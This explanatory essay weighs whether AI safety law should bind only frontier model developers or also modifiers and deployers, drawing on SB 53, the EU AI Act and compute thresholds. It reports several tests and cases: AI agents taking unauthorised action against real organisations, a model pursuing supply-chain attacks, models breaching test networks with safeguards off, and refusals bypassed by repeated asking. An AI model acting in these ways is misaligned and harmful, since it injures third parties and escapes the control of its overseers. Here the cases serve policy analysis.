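# Should AI safety law cover only frontier model developers or also those who adapt and deploy AI?

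## Who builds, adapts and uses an AI system, and what a law can attach to

AI safety law is legislation meant to prevent harms from artificial intelligence, ranging from errors in medical records to pathogens made by terrorists. The European Union and California have both enacted such laws. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers only companies that train very large AI models. The EU's AI Act also places duties on organisations that build products on such models or use those products. Lawmakers and scholars disagree about which design is better. Much of the disagreement is about which company makes which decisions when several contribute to one AI product, and how much each can see of what the others did.

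### One product, from training run to hospital ward

Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* uses the example of software that summarises doctors' notes. A large developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic trains a general model. A medical software firm adapts that model to clinical work. A hospital then buys the software, and its doctors read the summaries alongside the full notes or instead of them.

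The developer decides what data to train on, which general tests to run, what safeguards to build in and what to document. It knows the model better than anyone else, and it can retrain the model or tighten a safeguard for every customer at once. But it cannot foresee every clinical use. For example, cardiologists use "MS" to mean mitral stenosis, while neurologists use it to mean multiple sclerosis. An AI company has no particular reason to test how its model interprets the abbreviation in a hospital records system that both use.

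The software firm does know this sort of thing, or can find out. It decides how to adapt the model, how to validate the summaries on clinical cases, whether a person must review each one, and how to track errors once the product is on sale. But it cannot easily identify weaknesses that came with the base model, because it took no part in the training and often has no access to the model's internal workings.

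The hospital decides whether to buy the software, which wards get it, and whether a doctor may rely on a summary without opening the notes behind it. It can also switch the software off. It knows the most about how the software is used, but *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that users may not know about limitations and failure modes that someone earlier in the chain has already found. The same paper says that firms in the middle of the chain are often smaller and less technically able than the developer, yet they customise the model for the settings where harm occurs.

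Suppose a summary leaves out a penicillin allergy and the patient is injured. The base model might tend to drop short items from long documents. The software firm might have trained the model on sample summaries that never listed allergies. Or the summary might have been adequate for its intended purpose, and the hospital was wrong to let it replace the chart. The model's developer, the software firm or the hospital could perhaps have prevented the injury, but none of them had all the information needed to foresee it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), an analysis of the EU's AI Act, explains that companies that build systems on another company's model depend on that company's assurances about how the model behaves, so reducing risk requires several parties to act and to share what they know in time.

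### What happens to a model after training

The general model here is a foundation model, which is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. SB 53 defines a foundation model similarly, as one that is trained on a broad dataset, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinct tasks.

A frontier model is one of the most capable foundation models of its time. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study commissioned by California's governor, gave eight examples as of March 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok-3. Newer models have since overtaken all eight. Because the everyday meaning shifts as models improve, a statute needs a test that a company can apply to itself. SB 53 sets the threshold at more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations used to train the model, a measure called training compute. That threshold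 may change. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department must review the definition every year and recommend changes to the legislature, starting no later than January 1, 2027.

The medical software firm may adapt the model by fine-tuning it, which means training the finished model further, usually on a much smaller dataset. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites research that puts the typical cost of fine-tuning below 1% of the cost of training the original model. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes fine-tuning as joint production, in which the developer supplies the base model and the computers that do the fine-tuning, while the downstream firm contributes data and expertise from its own field. The developer charges for the computing, so it has a commercial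 interest in other companies modifying its model.

The software firm could instead leave the model alone and change only what surrounds it. This is configuration, and it covers:

- system instructions, the standing text that a model receives before any user types a word ("summarise in under 200 words; never suggest a diagnosis")
- tools, such as a search engine or a dosage calculator, that the model can call on
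- data access, for example to a patient's past records
- permissions, which settle what the software may do without a person's approval

Writers disagree about whether configuring a model modifies it. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, in *Global AI Governance*, conclude that a company that prompts a model carefully or connects it to an outside database has arguably not modified it at all. Williams and colleagues use a broader definition, which includes fine-tuning and also "scaffolding", meaning programs that structure a model's reasoning or let it act as an autonomous agent. The first view is easier to administer, since one can check whether the model's parameters have changed. But in some cases it is a poor guide to danger. Giving the notes software permission to write directly into medication orders could make it far more hazardous than a round of fine-tuning on discharge letters would, without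 altering any parameters.

A modifier is an organisation that changes another company's model, for instance by fine-tuning it. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work, or offers it to the public, without having trained the model. The hospital is a deployer. The software firm is a modifier if it fine-tunes the model, but is better described as a deployer if it only writes instructions and connects a database. Usage of these terms varies. Williams and colleagues call modifiers "downstream developers", while Hacker and colleagues apply "deployer" to companies that fine-tune. Under California's SB 53, a frontier developer "deploys" a model when it lets outsiders use it, alter it, copy it or build it into their own software. When OpenAI sells a software firm access to a frontier model, OpenAI, not the software firm, deploys the model in this sense.

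How much a modifier can change a model, and how much control the developer has over those changes, depends on how the developer makes the model available. Many developers keep the model on computers they control and sell access over the internet through an interface called an API. The developer can then limit what customers change and can cut a customer off. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters (the "weights") anyone can download, run and alter. After releasing the weights, the developer has far less oversight, and modifiers can make deeper changes. Williams and colleagues note that this is partly offset because a modifier that holds the weights may be better equipped to find and reduce the risks of its own changes than one that works through an API.

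Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reported in October 2026 that the best open-weight model at cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. At least for cyber tasks, anyone will probably soon be able to download models similar to those that developers can restrict today.

### Roles overlap, and the groups differ enormously in size

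Developer, modifier and deployer are roles, and a company can fill more than one of them. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, give the example of OpenAI, which runs a research lab, provides models to other companies and deploys its own chatbot. OpenAI could also sell a note-summarising product directly to hospitals, without a software firm in between. A hospital group could become a modifier by downloading an open-weight model and fine-tuning it on its own records.

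The roles also don't always form a simple chain. Cen and colleagues extracted business relationships from thousands of public documents and concluded that the industry looks more like a network than a line. The links they found include ByteDance accessing OpenAI's models through a licence with Microsoft's cloud service, and IBM renting models from OpenAI when a client's application needs a larger one. A hospital may be several contracts removed from the company that trained the model it relies on and have no direct dealings with it.

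There are few frontier developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, put the number at five to ten firms in the United States. Epoch AI's more recent *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* covers the computing power of five leading developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. This list is consistent with the earlier range, although Epoch chose which developers to track and did not attempt a full count.

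The figures for modifiers are much rougher. Williams and colleagues wrote in 2025 that modifiers appeared to number in the thousands. One of their indicators was Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, which then hosted more than 900,000, many of them apparently altered versions of existing ones. Another was Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models and grew from over 1,000 client organisations in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of that year. Neither figure is a count of modifiers, because one person can upload dozens of models and many Azure OpenAI customers presumably never modified any.

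The newest data do not settle the matter. Cen and colleagues started from 36 large model providers, searched documents dating from November 2022 to October 2026, and found about 9,700 organisations, or some 4,500 after stricter filtering that, among other things, dropped names that hardly ever appeared. These totals overstate the number of modifiers and deployers in that they also include chipmakers, investors, universities and government agencies. But they also badly undercount both groups, because the search found fewer of the organisations further removed from the big providers. A firm that sells notes software to four hospitals, for example, is unlikely to be included.

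Deployers almost certainly outnumber modifiers by a wide margin, though no source in this literature gives a total. An organisation becomes a deployer by using an AI product, and one modifier's product can have hundreds of customers.

### Trigger, duty-bearer and duty

A proposal to "regulate models" or "regulate uses" may mean any of several things. It helps to separate what fact brings the law into play (the trigger), who must act as a result, and what they must do. Bommasani and colleagues treat a law's scope as a matter of matching obligations to entities, usually with a threshold, a fixed value of some quantity above which heavier duties apply. Ball and Ramakrishnan distinguish a law's trigger from its substance. The duty-bearer should also be considered separately, because the trigger does not determine who it is. For example, a legislature could base the trigger on a model's size and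 then require every hospital that uses a model that meets it to report accidents.

SB 53 uses the size of a model to help decide which companies bear its fullest set of duties, but the duties themselves concern the company's conduct. They fall on a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and that, together with its affiliates, had annual revenues above $500 million. Such a company must publish a framework that describes, among other things, its internal governance, how it protects unreleased weights against theft, and how it handles catastrophic risks from using its own models in-house. It must send the state summaries of its assessments of those in-house risks, by default every three months. It must also give employees who work on such risks an anonymous channel for raising concerns.

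In the clinical-notes case, the developer has all these duties if it meets both tests. The software firm has none of them under the statute's wording, because it has itself used only a small fraction of the computing power in question. The hospital has none either.

The three main kinds of regulation are named for what triggers them. Model-based regulation applies because of features of a model, such as the compute used to train it. Entity-based regulation applies because of features of a company. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who favour this kind, give the example of a developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. Use-based regulation applies because of what somebody uses AI for, such as hiring, lending or medical care.

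The categories are not always clear-cut. Ball and Ramakrishnan treat training compute as a property of the model, while Bommasani and colleagues classify it as a cost. They have separate categories for properties of the developer, results of testing the model, and impact, which might be measured by the number of users. SB 53 is a hybrid under either scheme because it has both a compute test and a revenue test.

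Use-based rules can cover developers and distributors as well as deployers, though they are often taken to cover deployers only. Texas's House Bill 1709, which state legislators considered until March 2025, would have applied to AI systems that make decisions with a material effect on a person's access to services such as healthcare, banking or education, or on the terms of that access. Ball and Ramakrishnan read its definition of a decision as broad enough to include small steps towards a final decision, so a summary that influences whether a patient gets a referral might well have counted. The bill would have required risk management plans and impact assessments from businesses that use such systems, except small ones, and from the companies that distribute and develop them. Use on a single hospital ward could therefore have created paperwork for the hospital, the software firm and the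 developer.

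## The case for limiting safety law to frontier developers

In 2023 many enacted and proposed AI rules focused on sensitive settings such as policing and critical infrastructure. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, considered these rules valuable but expected them to miss some of the most severe risks. A model can acquire a dangerous capability that its developer didn't predict or notice. Users keep finding ways around a released model's safeguards. Models also spread through open release, theft or imitation to criminals and hostile governments that no regulator can supervise. In February 2023, for example, Meta announced its LLaMA model and let researchers apply to download the weights. Within a week people had posted the weights on several websites, in breach of Meta's terms.

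Rules for hospitals and police forces would do little about these risks, so Anderljung and colleagues wanted governments to regulate the companies that train the models. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting, and discussed licensing. Some contributors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which such a law might well cover, though not every contributor endorsed every claim.

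This line of thought can lead to a modest claim, that legislators should begin with frontier developers and give them the heaviest duties, or to a strong one, that nobody else needs new duties at all. Anderljung and colleagues made only the modest claim. They called frontier regulation one part of a broader set of policies and urged governments to deal with the harms of existing AI systems as well.

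Put together, the supporters' reasoning has four premises:

1. The gravest risks, such as help with weapons, large cyberattacks and deceptive behaviour, come from capabilities and tendencies that form during training.
2. Only the developer can detect and correct them.
3. A few rich companies can bear the cost of safety duties, while duties on every user would slow the adoption of AI.
4. Regulators have little expertise and should spend it where the stakes are highest.

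### Where dangerous capabilities come from

The best current evidence that grave risks originate in training comes from tests of hacking ability. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks and measures how far a model gets in attacking them without human help. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step attack on one of these networks, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. That network was small and weakly defended. AISI built harder networks for its next tests, including one called Zero Energy, which had stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in.

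Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into the Zero Energy test network in every run they completed, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports 11 successes out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra, whose median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. All three models faced the same network, so the difference probably lies in the models, and therefore in what OpenAI did before any customer used them.

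AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The results therefore don't show what an ordinary customer could get the public versions to do. But the test is still good evidence for the premise, which is about where the capability comes from.

The evidence on weapons is older and less direct. Bommasani and colleagues reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists, and that Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out the need for them. A model that answers virologists' questions well might still be of limited help to someone trying to grow and spread a virus.

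AISI's tests in 2026 also revealed dangerous tendencies. According to AISI, it was comparing two simulated networks, using seven models over 122 runs, when AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI later investigated why one of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software or suppliers they already trust. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra behaves this way in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Differences between models in the same kind of test again point to training. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue more generally that even when a deceptive or disobedient model does harm in use, training has already "baked" the dangerous property into it.

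However, danger can also come from how a model is modified and used after training. AISI has also found that agents solve harder tasks when testers let them use more computing power while they work. Anderljung and colleagues listed several other ways to improve a finished model's performance, including fine-tuning it, giving it a search engine, and telling it to reason step by step. In 2023, Stanford researchers spent less than $600 fine-tuning LLaMA in an attempt to recreate ChatGPT. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves accept that AI systems' risks increasingly come from the surrounding software and computing power as well as from the underlying models.

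Models that work only with proteins are an awkward case for the premise. Some could be dangerous in the wrong hands, yet they are too specialised to count as frontier models. AISI reported in October 2026 that developers can make open-weight protein models safer by filtering the training data. However, someone who later fine-tunes such a model might undo the effect of the filtering and restore a danger the developer had removed.

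Supporters can reply that tools and computing power mostly amplify abilities that a model already has. The Zero Energy results give this some support, since Constantin reports that the successful models built or repaired their own tools during the attack. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that frontier companies will, for the foreseeable future, build and control most widely used systems, including the surrounding software. This seems right for hacking and misbehaving agents. It is less convincing for biology, where Anderljung and colleagues themselves excluded specialised models from their definition and suggested more targeted rules. The premise therefore holds for most, but not all, of the gravest risks we have evidence about.

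### Who can find a danger and fix it

Developers can make some safety improvements that nobody else can, as OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra illustrates. Before release, OpenAI announced that preliminary tests could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability. By the company's definition, a Critical model can, for example, find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and write working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI then strengthened the safeguards and reported that, in its tests of attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. New training techniques contributed to the improvement.

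A hospital could have done none of this, because it had no access to the unreleased model and could not have retrained it. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that users will generally have little ability to detect a model's dangerous properties and may themselves be the victims. It would be odd to make a hospital responsible for noticing that a model is about to blackmail it. Anderljung and colleagues argue that those most likely to misuse a model are criminals and hostile states, who will ignore any legal duty.

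But outsiders can also find dangers of this kind, so the word "only" in the premise is too strong. AISI, not the developer, ran the Zero Energy tests. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that developers alone cannot fully understand the risks of their models, and they recommend evaluation by outsiders, who are more numerous, more varied and more independent than a company's own staff. The case for regulating developers first still largely holds, because outsiders need developers' cooperation. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off, which only OpenAI could supply. If a legislature wants outsiders to look for dangers, it will probably have to require developers to give them access.

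Open-weight models are a bigger problem, and the best of them trail closed models at hacking by less than a year. Once a developer publishes the weights, it cannot take the model back, and anyone can strip out the safeguards, though sometimes that is hardly necessary. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

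Once a developer releases a model, it loses most of its power to correct it. As a supporter could rightly argue, this makes it even more important to regulate the developer before release. But it also means that only the companies that host, modify or deploy a particular copy can still do anything about that copy.

Developers also cannot foresee much about particular uses, as the two medical meanings of "MS" illustrate. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that whether an output is harmful may depend almost entirely on circumstances the developer cannot see. For example, a model might alter a photograph of a person in the same way for disinformation as for an art project to which that person agreed.

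Developers also don't reliably learn about such things later. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2024 index that scored developers on how much they disclose. The average score for disclosing the effects of their models after release was 15%, the lowest for any area. Some of that is because developers choose not to share what they know, but the developer of an open-weight model may not have the information. Even closed models can surprise their developers. Years after OpenAI first released GPT-3, a user discovered that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction.

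The premise is plausible if it is narrowed to hidden capabilities or tendencies in a closed model, which only frontier developers can reliably find and correct, with outside testers' help. The software firm or the hospital can also prevent an omitted penicillin allergy, and will often be better placed to do so than the developer. The narrower premise is a good reason to give developers duties that nobody else could perform, but it does not justify excusing the software firm and the hospital from duties they could perform better.

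### Who can afford the duties, and the cost of slower adoption

Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that a frontier system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to produce. For a company that only just met their $1 billion spending test, a safety programme costing $10 million a year would add about 1% to its AI research budget. If a small clinic had to pay even $10,000 a year, it might well decide to do without AI.

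The more ambitious part of the premise is that duties on users would harm society far more than the paperwork alone would. Ball and Ramakrishnan draw on the researcher Jeffrey Ding, who has argued that the economic benefits of a new technology often come more from diffusion, its spread through the economy, than from the original invention. This is especially true of general-purpose technologies, which are useful in many industries. They also tend to spread better when many people can experiment with them than when a central authority decides how to use them.

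Extending safety law to those who deploy AI could discourage them from finding new uses for it. Suppose a nurse notices that the software her hospital bought to summarise notes can also put discharge instructions into plain language for patients. If she can simply try it, the hospital may discover a valuable use that neither the developer nor the management had thought of. But if the law requires a written assessment for every new use that could affect a patient's care, she must ask a manager, who must ask a lawyer, who must ask the software firm how the model works. Many people in her position would not bother. Across wards, schools and offices, the loss could be large, though nobody would know which uses had been missed.

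Ball and Ramakrishnan thought that Texas's HB 1709, because it defined a decision broadly, would have moved choices about AI to senior managers and deterred some companies from using AI at all. They predict this but don't measure how much adoption such a law would prevent. Ding's work supports the claim that diffusion and experimentation are valuable, but how much a legal duty would reduce them is a separate empirical question, and the answer surely depends on the duty.

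Some duties are light, such as a requirement to report accidents, which Bommasani and colleagues point out burdens a company only when an accident happens. They favour making reporting compulsory for developers and voluntary for users, but even a compulsory version for hospitals would not stop the nurse from trying her idea. Safety rules can also make people more willing to use a technology. Bommasani and colleagues cite seat belts and building codes as rules that supported both innovation and public trust. A hospital might buy notes software sooner if it knew the law required the seller to test the software on clinical cases.

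Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that legislators would struggle to write better rules for users because they would need to know in advance which uses are dangerous. Most legislators are generalists with little time to study a technology whose uses keep changing. They add that a rule written today would build in today's assumptions about how people ought to work. These are serious objections to long statutory lists of risky uses, but they are much weaker against a duty to report serious injuries, which does not depend on anyone predicting the use that will cause them.

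Frontier developers will also not necessarily be rich. Bommasani and colleagues warn that small organisations can build influential and potentially risky models, and give the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. Even OpenAI and Anthropic looked small by some conventional measures, such as headcount, in 2025. A legislature that exempts companies below a certain size risks exempting one with a dangerous model, but if it covers every developer of a capable model, some may struggle with the cost.

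### Where regulators should put their experts

Toner and Fist, two policy researchers who ran workshops on frontier regulation in 2023, found that government agencies lacked capacity on AI, particularly frontier AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought in 2025 that money alone would not soon solve this, because officials' time, attention and technical competence would remain scarce.

The UK government (2025) described AISI's testing team as the biggest of any government-backed AI body in the world. In its first two years or so, AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems. Constantin reports that Zero Energy alone took five months to design, build and secure. A team working at this rate can monitor five or ten frontier developers, but it could not examine the thousands of organisations that modify models, let alone everyone who deploys them.

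But supervising a hospital's use of AI takes different skills from testing a model for hacking ability. An inspector needs to understand hospitals to find out whether doctors are relying on AI summaries without opening patients' notes. Many countries already have health inspectors, bank supervisors and employment regulators. Bommasani and colleagues recommend sending reports of AI accidents to the agencies that know the field, and note that existing legal powers may be enough to deal with some of the problems. If those agencies do the work, frontier testing need not lose any staff.

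Supporters can point to Toner and Fist's finding that the shortage extended to AI in general. A health regulator judging whether a software firm fine-tuned a model competently will want engineers too, and may compete with AISI and its counterparts to hire them. The shortage is therefore a good reason to avoid imposing technically demanding duties on thousands of small firms, but a weaker reason to avoid simple ones, such as requiring a doctor to check each summary. The shortage may also shrink, since Toner and Fist hoped that a modest registry of frontier models would help a regulator build expertise over time.

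The premise also depends on knowing where the stakes are highest. In mid-2025 Bommasani and colleagues, following an international scientific report, distinguished harms with clear evidence, such as scams, bias, unreliable outputs and breaches of privacy, from harms for which the evidence was growing but still unclear, such as AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of human control. The evidence on hacking is much stronger now, but people who give most weight to harms already happening may still send more of the experts elsewhere, while those most concerned with the worst possible outcomes will send them to the frontier developers. Toner and Fist, who supported frontier regulation, warned that focusing on it exclusively would neglect problems such as algorithmic discrimination, which do not mainly come from the most advanced systems.

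### Frontier developers first, or frontier developers only

The premises give the modest claim much more support than they give the strong one.

| Premise | Support for regulating frontier developers first | What someone must add to show that nobody else needs new duties |
|---|---|---|
| The gravest risks form in training | Legislators should start with the companies that do the training | Lesser risks, and dangers that modifiers add, call for no new law |
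| Only the developer can detect and correct them | Developers should have the duties that nobody else can perform | Modifiers and deployers can do nothing useful that the law does not already require |
| Rich companies can pay, and duties on users slow adoption | Duties on developers are affordable | Even light or narrow duties on users would cost more than the harm they prevent |
| Regulators' expertise is scarce | Governments should build up frontier expertise first | The shortage will last, and regulators of particular industries cannot fill the gap |

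Slower adoption is the only consideration here that counts directly against placing duties on the many ordinary users. That a risk begins in training, for instance, does not rule out a second set of rules for hospitals. The strong claim therefore depends heavily on the predicted loss of adoption, and also on whether the laws that already bind deployers, such as those on negligence and discrimination, are adequate. If existing law deals well with a hospital's mistakes, a new duty adds cost for little benefit, but if it does not, the strong claim is hard to defend even if all four premises are true.

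The best-known writers on this side have mostly stopped short of arguing that safety law should cover only frontier developers. Bommasani and colleagues took no position on particular bills and focused on frontier models because of the governor's request. They suggested that policymakers might want different obligations for the original developer and for a company that modifies the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan went further in opposing rules for users, and observed that many foreseeable misuses of AI, such as identity fraud, are already illegal. But they accepted that some rules triggered by use may be warranted, though not as the first resort for frontier AI.

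In 2026, this position appeared in draft federal legislation in the United States. PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) described a proposal circulating in Congress that concentrates on frontier developers and leaves most deployers outside its direct scope. Such a law fits the modest claim that frontier developers should come first, because Congress could add duties for deployers later and states could do so in the meantime. The effect changes if the law also preempts, or displaces, state law. A draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If Congress regulated only frontier developers and also displaced state rules for deployers, deployers would have no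 AI-specific duties for those three years, even if every member who voted for the law believed only that frontier developers should come first.

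## Identifying frontier models by training compute

A law that covers only frontier developers needs a way to identify frontier models, and most legislators have chosen training compute. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, but California kept the threshold. Maldonado writes in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that New York and Illinois did too. The EU's threshold is ten times lower. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations counts as posing "systemic risk", and its developer has extra duties, unless the developer can show that the model is less capable than the most advanced models. Biden's order also set a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The European Commission uses 10²³ as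 a rough sign that a model is general-purpose.

### Why legislators chose compute

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends using training compute to identify frontier models. The main advantage of this measure is that it tracks ability. Researchers have found regularities, called scaling laws, in which more training compute brings lower loss, a score for how badly a model predicts text. Models with lower loss tend to do better at practical tasks. A more able model can also do more damage, because people can misuse it for worse things and more of them come to rely on it.

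Developers can also estimate training compute before training begins, because they plan large runs in detail before paying for them. A regulator can therefore ask for precautions during training, such as protecting the weights against theft, when there is no finished model to test. The company that rents out the chips can check the compute figure without seeing the model's design. Because compute costs money, a compute threshold also exempts small firms without the law having to define them. Heim and Koessler estimate that the chips for the main training run cost about $7 million for 10²⁵ operations and $70 million for 10²⁶, at 2024 prices.

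Heim and Koessler call training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. Compute predicts loss, loss predicts ability and ability predicts risk, but each prediction is imprecise.

### Working out a model's compute

For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations the computer performs per parameter for each token. It takes about two to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how the parameter should change. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these models the formula counts only the active parameters.

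Suppose a developer trains a model with 200 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens:

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁵

This is more than twice the EU's threshold but about a quarter of California's. To reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the developer would have to train on about 83 trillion tokens or make the model about four times as large.

Developers can also estimate training compute from the hardware they use. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. Training the example model would therefore take 10,000 such chips nearly 13 weeks, and longer in practice, because chips don't run at full speed throughout. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study for the European Commission, Erben, Negele and colleagues, including Heim, recommend that developers report both estimates.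 A large gap between them would suggest a mistake or a false report.

### Ability that the calculation misses

The formula counts only training compute, but a trained model can get better results by doing more work on each question. Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and a user can also run the same model many times and keep the best attempt. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that an ability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers at once might take only 10²⁴ in one that reasons at length or makes repeated attempts. These figures are illustrative, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also treats training compute and the compute used to answer questions as roughly interchangeable for hard reasoning tasks.

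OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, was an early case. It cost users 80% less than o1-preview, a larger reasoning model, yet scored 70% on a hard American school mathematics exam, against 44.6% for o1-preview and 74.4% for the full o1. It was weaker at general factual knowledge, so it was near the frontier only for some tasks. OpenAI didn't publish o1-mini's training compute, so outsiders can't tell whether it exceeded each compute threshold.

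Bommasani and colleagues' eight examples of frontier models in March 2025 included QwQ-32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and R1, from DeepSeek. QwQ-32B has about 32 billion parameters, so Alibaba would have needed about 52 trillion tokens to reach even the EU's threshold in pretraining, the main run in which a model learns to predict text. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, puts the leading models of the time at around 15 trillion tokens. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for the model on which it built R1, which implies about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. California's advisers therefore counted R1 as a frontier model when its base model had used about a thirtieth of the compute that California's law would require a few months later.

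Few developers publish enough information for anyone to repeat this calculation for 2026 models. The closest current example may be Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Its results on cyber tasks show that a developer outside the best-known American companies can stay within months of the frontier, but they don't show how much compute that took.

Compute thresholds can also miss training done after pretraining. Developers now follow the main run with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training process reinforces whatever led to good answers. In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised regulators to leave all such later training out of the count. They wrote that fine-tuning added little to the total and that measuring it again for every altered version would be impractical, though they accepted that later improvements could be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute.

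By 2025 the advice had changed to counting all computation that directly contributes to the parameters of the released model. Erben and colleagues recommended this after finding that the link between pretraining compute and ability had weakened. EU law and SB 53 both count later training too. Even so, the example model would need another 7.6 × 10²⁵ operations of reinforcement learning, over three times its pretraining, to cross California's threshold. At least one proposed international treaty addresses this with a separate limit on later training. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), it would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations in total and later training above 10²³.

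*A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) describes a growing body of research suggesting that reinforcement learning mostly draws out what a model could already do after pretraining. If so, pretraining compute still limits how far later training can go, which gives some support to using compute as the measure. But the paper also reports that distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, can give the small model new reasoning abilities.

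Distillation is therefore probably the most serious problem for compute thresholds. Suppose a developer trains a 30-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, many of them written by a frontier model. Training the small model takes 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below both the EU's and California's thresholds, no matter how large the frontier model was. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* reports that small models often learn more from distillation than from their own reinforcement learning. New York's law originally covered distilled models, but Maldonado writes that amendments in March 2026 removed them to match California's text.

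The compute thresholds apply to each model separately, so a developer could also stay below them by combining several models. For example, a product might use ten specialised models that divide up a task and correct each other's work. If each was trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations, the total would be 2 × 10²⁶, yet none would be a frontier model in California. It is unclear how often a team of weaker models can match one strong model, and it surely depends on the task.

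### What to count

People who agree that training compute is the right measure may still disagree about the total. The AI Act's explanatory text includes the compute used to generate synthetic data, which is training material produced by another model. Generating text takes only about two operations per parameter per token. If the 200-billion-parameter model in the example wrote a trillion tokens for a successor, this would add 4 × 10²³ operations to the successor's total, a negligible amount for a frontier model. But if the successor's total also had to include the compute that trained the earlier model, it would start at 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, already above the EU's threshold before the successor's own training began.

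A developer might also abandon a training run halfway, learn from what went wrong and start again. The rule that Erben and colleagues recommend would presumably exclude the compute used in the abandoned run, because none of its parameters end up in the released model. This seems sensible if the legislature wants to predict what the model can do, but it would understate the developer's resources if the legislature cares about those.

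Erben and colleagues warn that any such rule also gives developers a reason to arrange their training to avoid it. One remedy they suggest is to look for models that perform unusually well for the compute their developers report. This could expose false reports, but it would also flag honest developers who had found a more efficient method.

### More models cross each line every year

A compute threshold can miss dangerous models that fall below it, and as computing gets cheaper, it will also cover more models that aren't dangerous. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of computing a dollar buys from AI chips doubles every 2.1 years. If that continues, a training run that cost $70 million in 2024 will cost about $10 million in 2030.

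When Biden signed his order in 2023, no model on the market had passed 10²⁶ operations of training compute. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first known to pass it. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecast around 30 such models by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and over 200 by the start of 2030.

| Line (operations) | Main legal use | Approximate chip cost, 2024 | Models above it |
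|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | Sign of a general-purpose model in the EU; biology models in Biden's order | $70,000 | At least 324 by May 2025 |
| 10²⁵ | Presumption of systemic risk in the EU | $7 million | 33 publicly disclosed, in an Epoch AI count |
| 10²⁶ | California, New York and Illinois; Biden's order | $70 million | About 30 forecast by the start of 2027 |

These counts leave out many models, because the forecast covers only "notable" ones and Epoch AI counts versions that share the same pretraining as one model. R1 and the model it was built on, for example, count as one. However, the number of models is a poor guide to how many companies a law covers, since one developer may release several large models a year.

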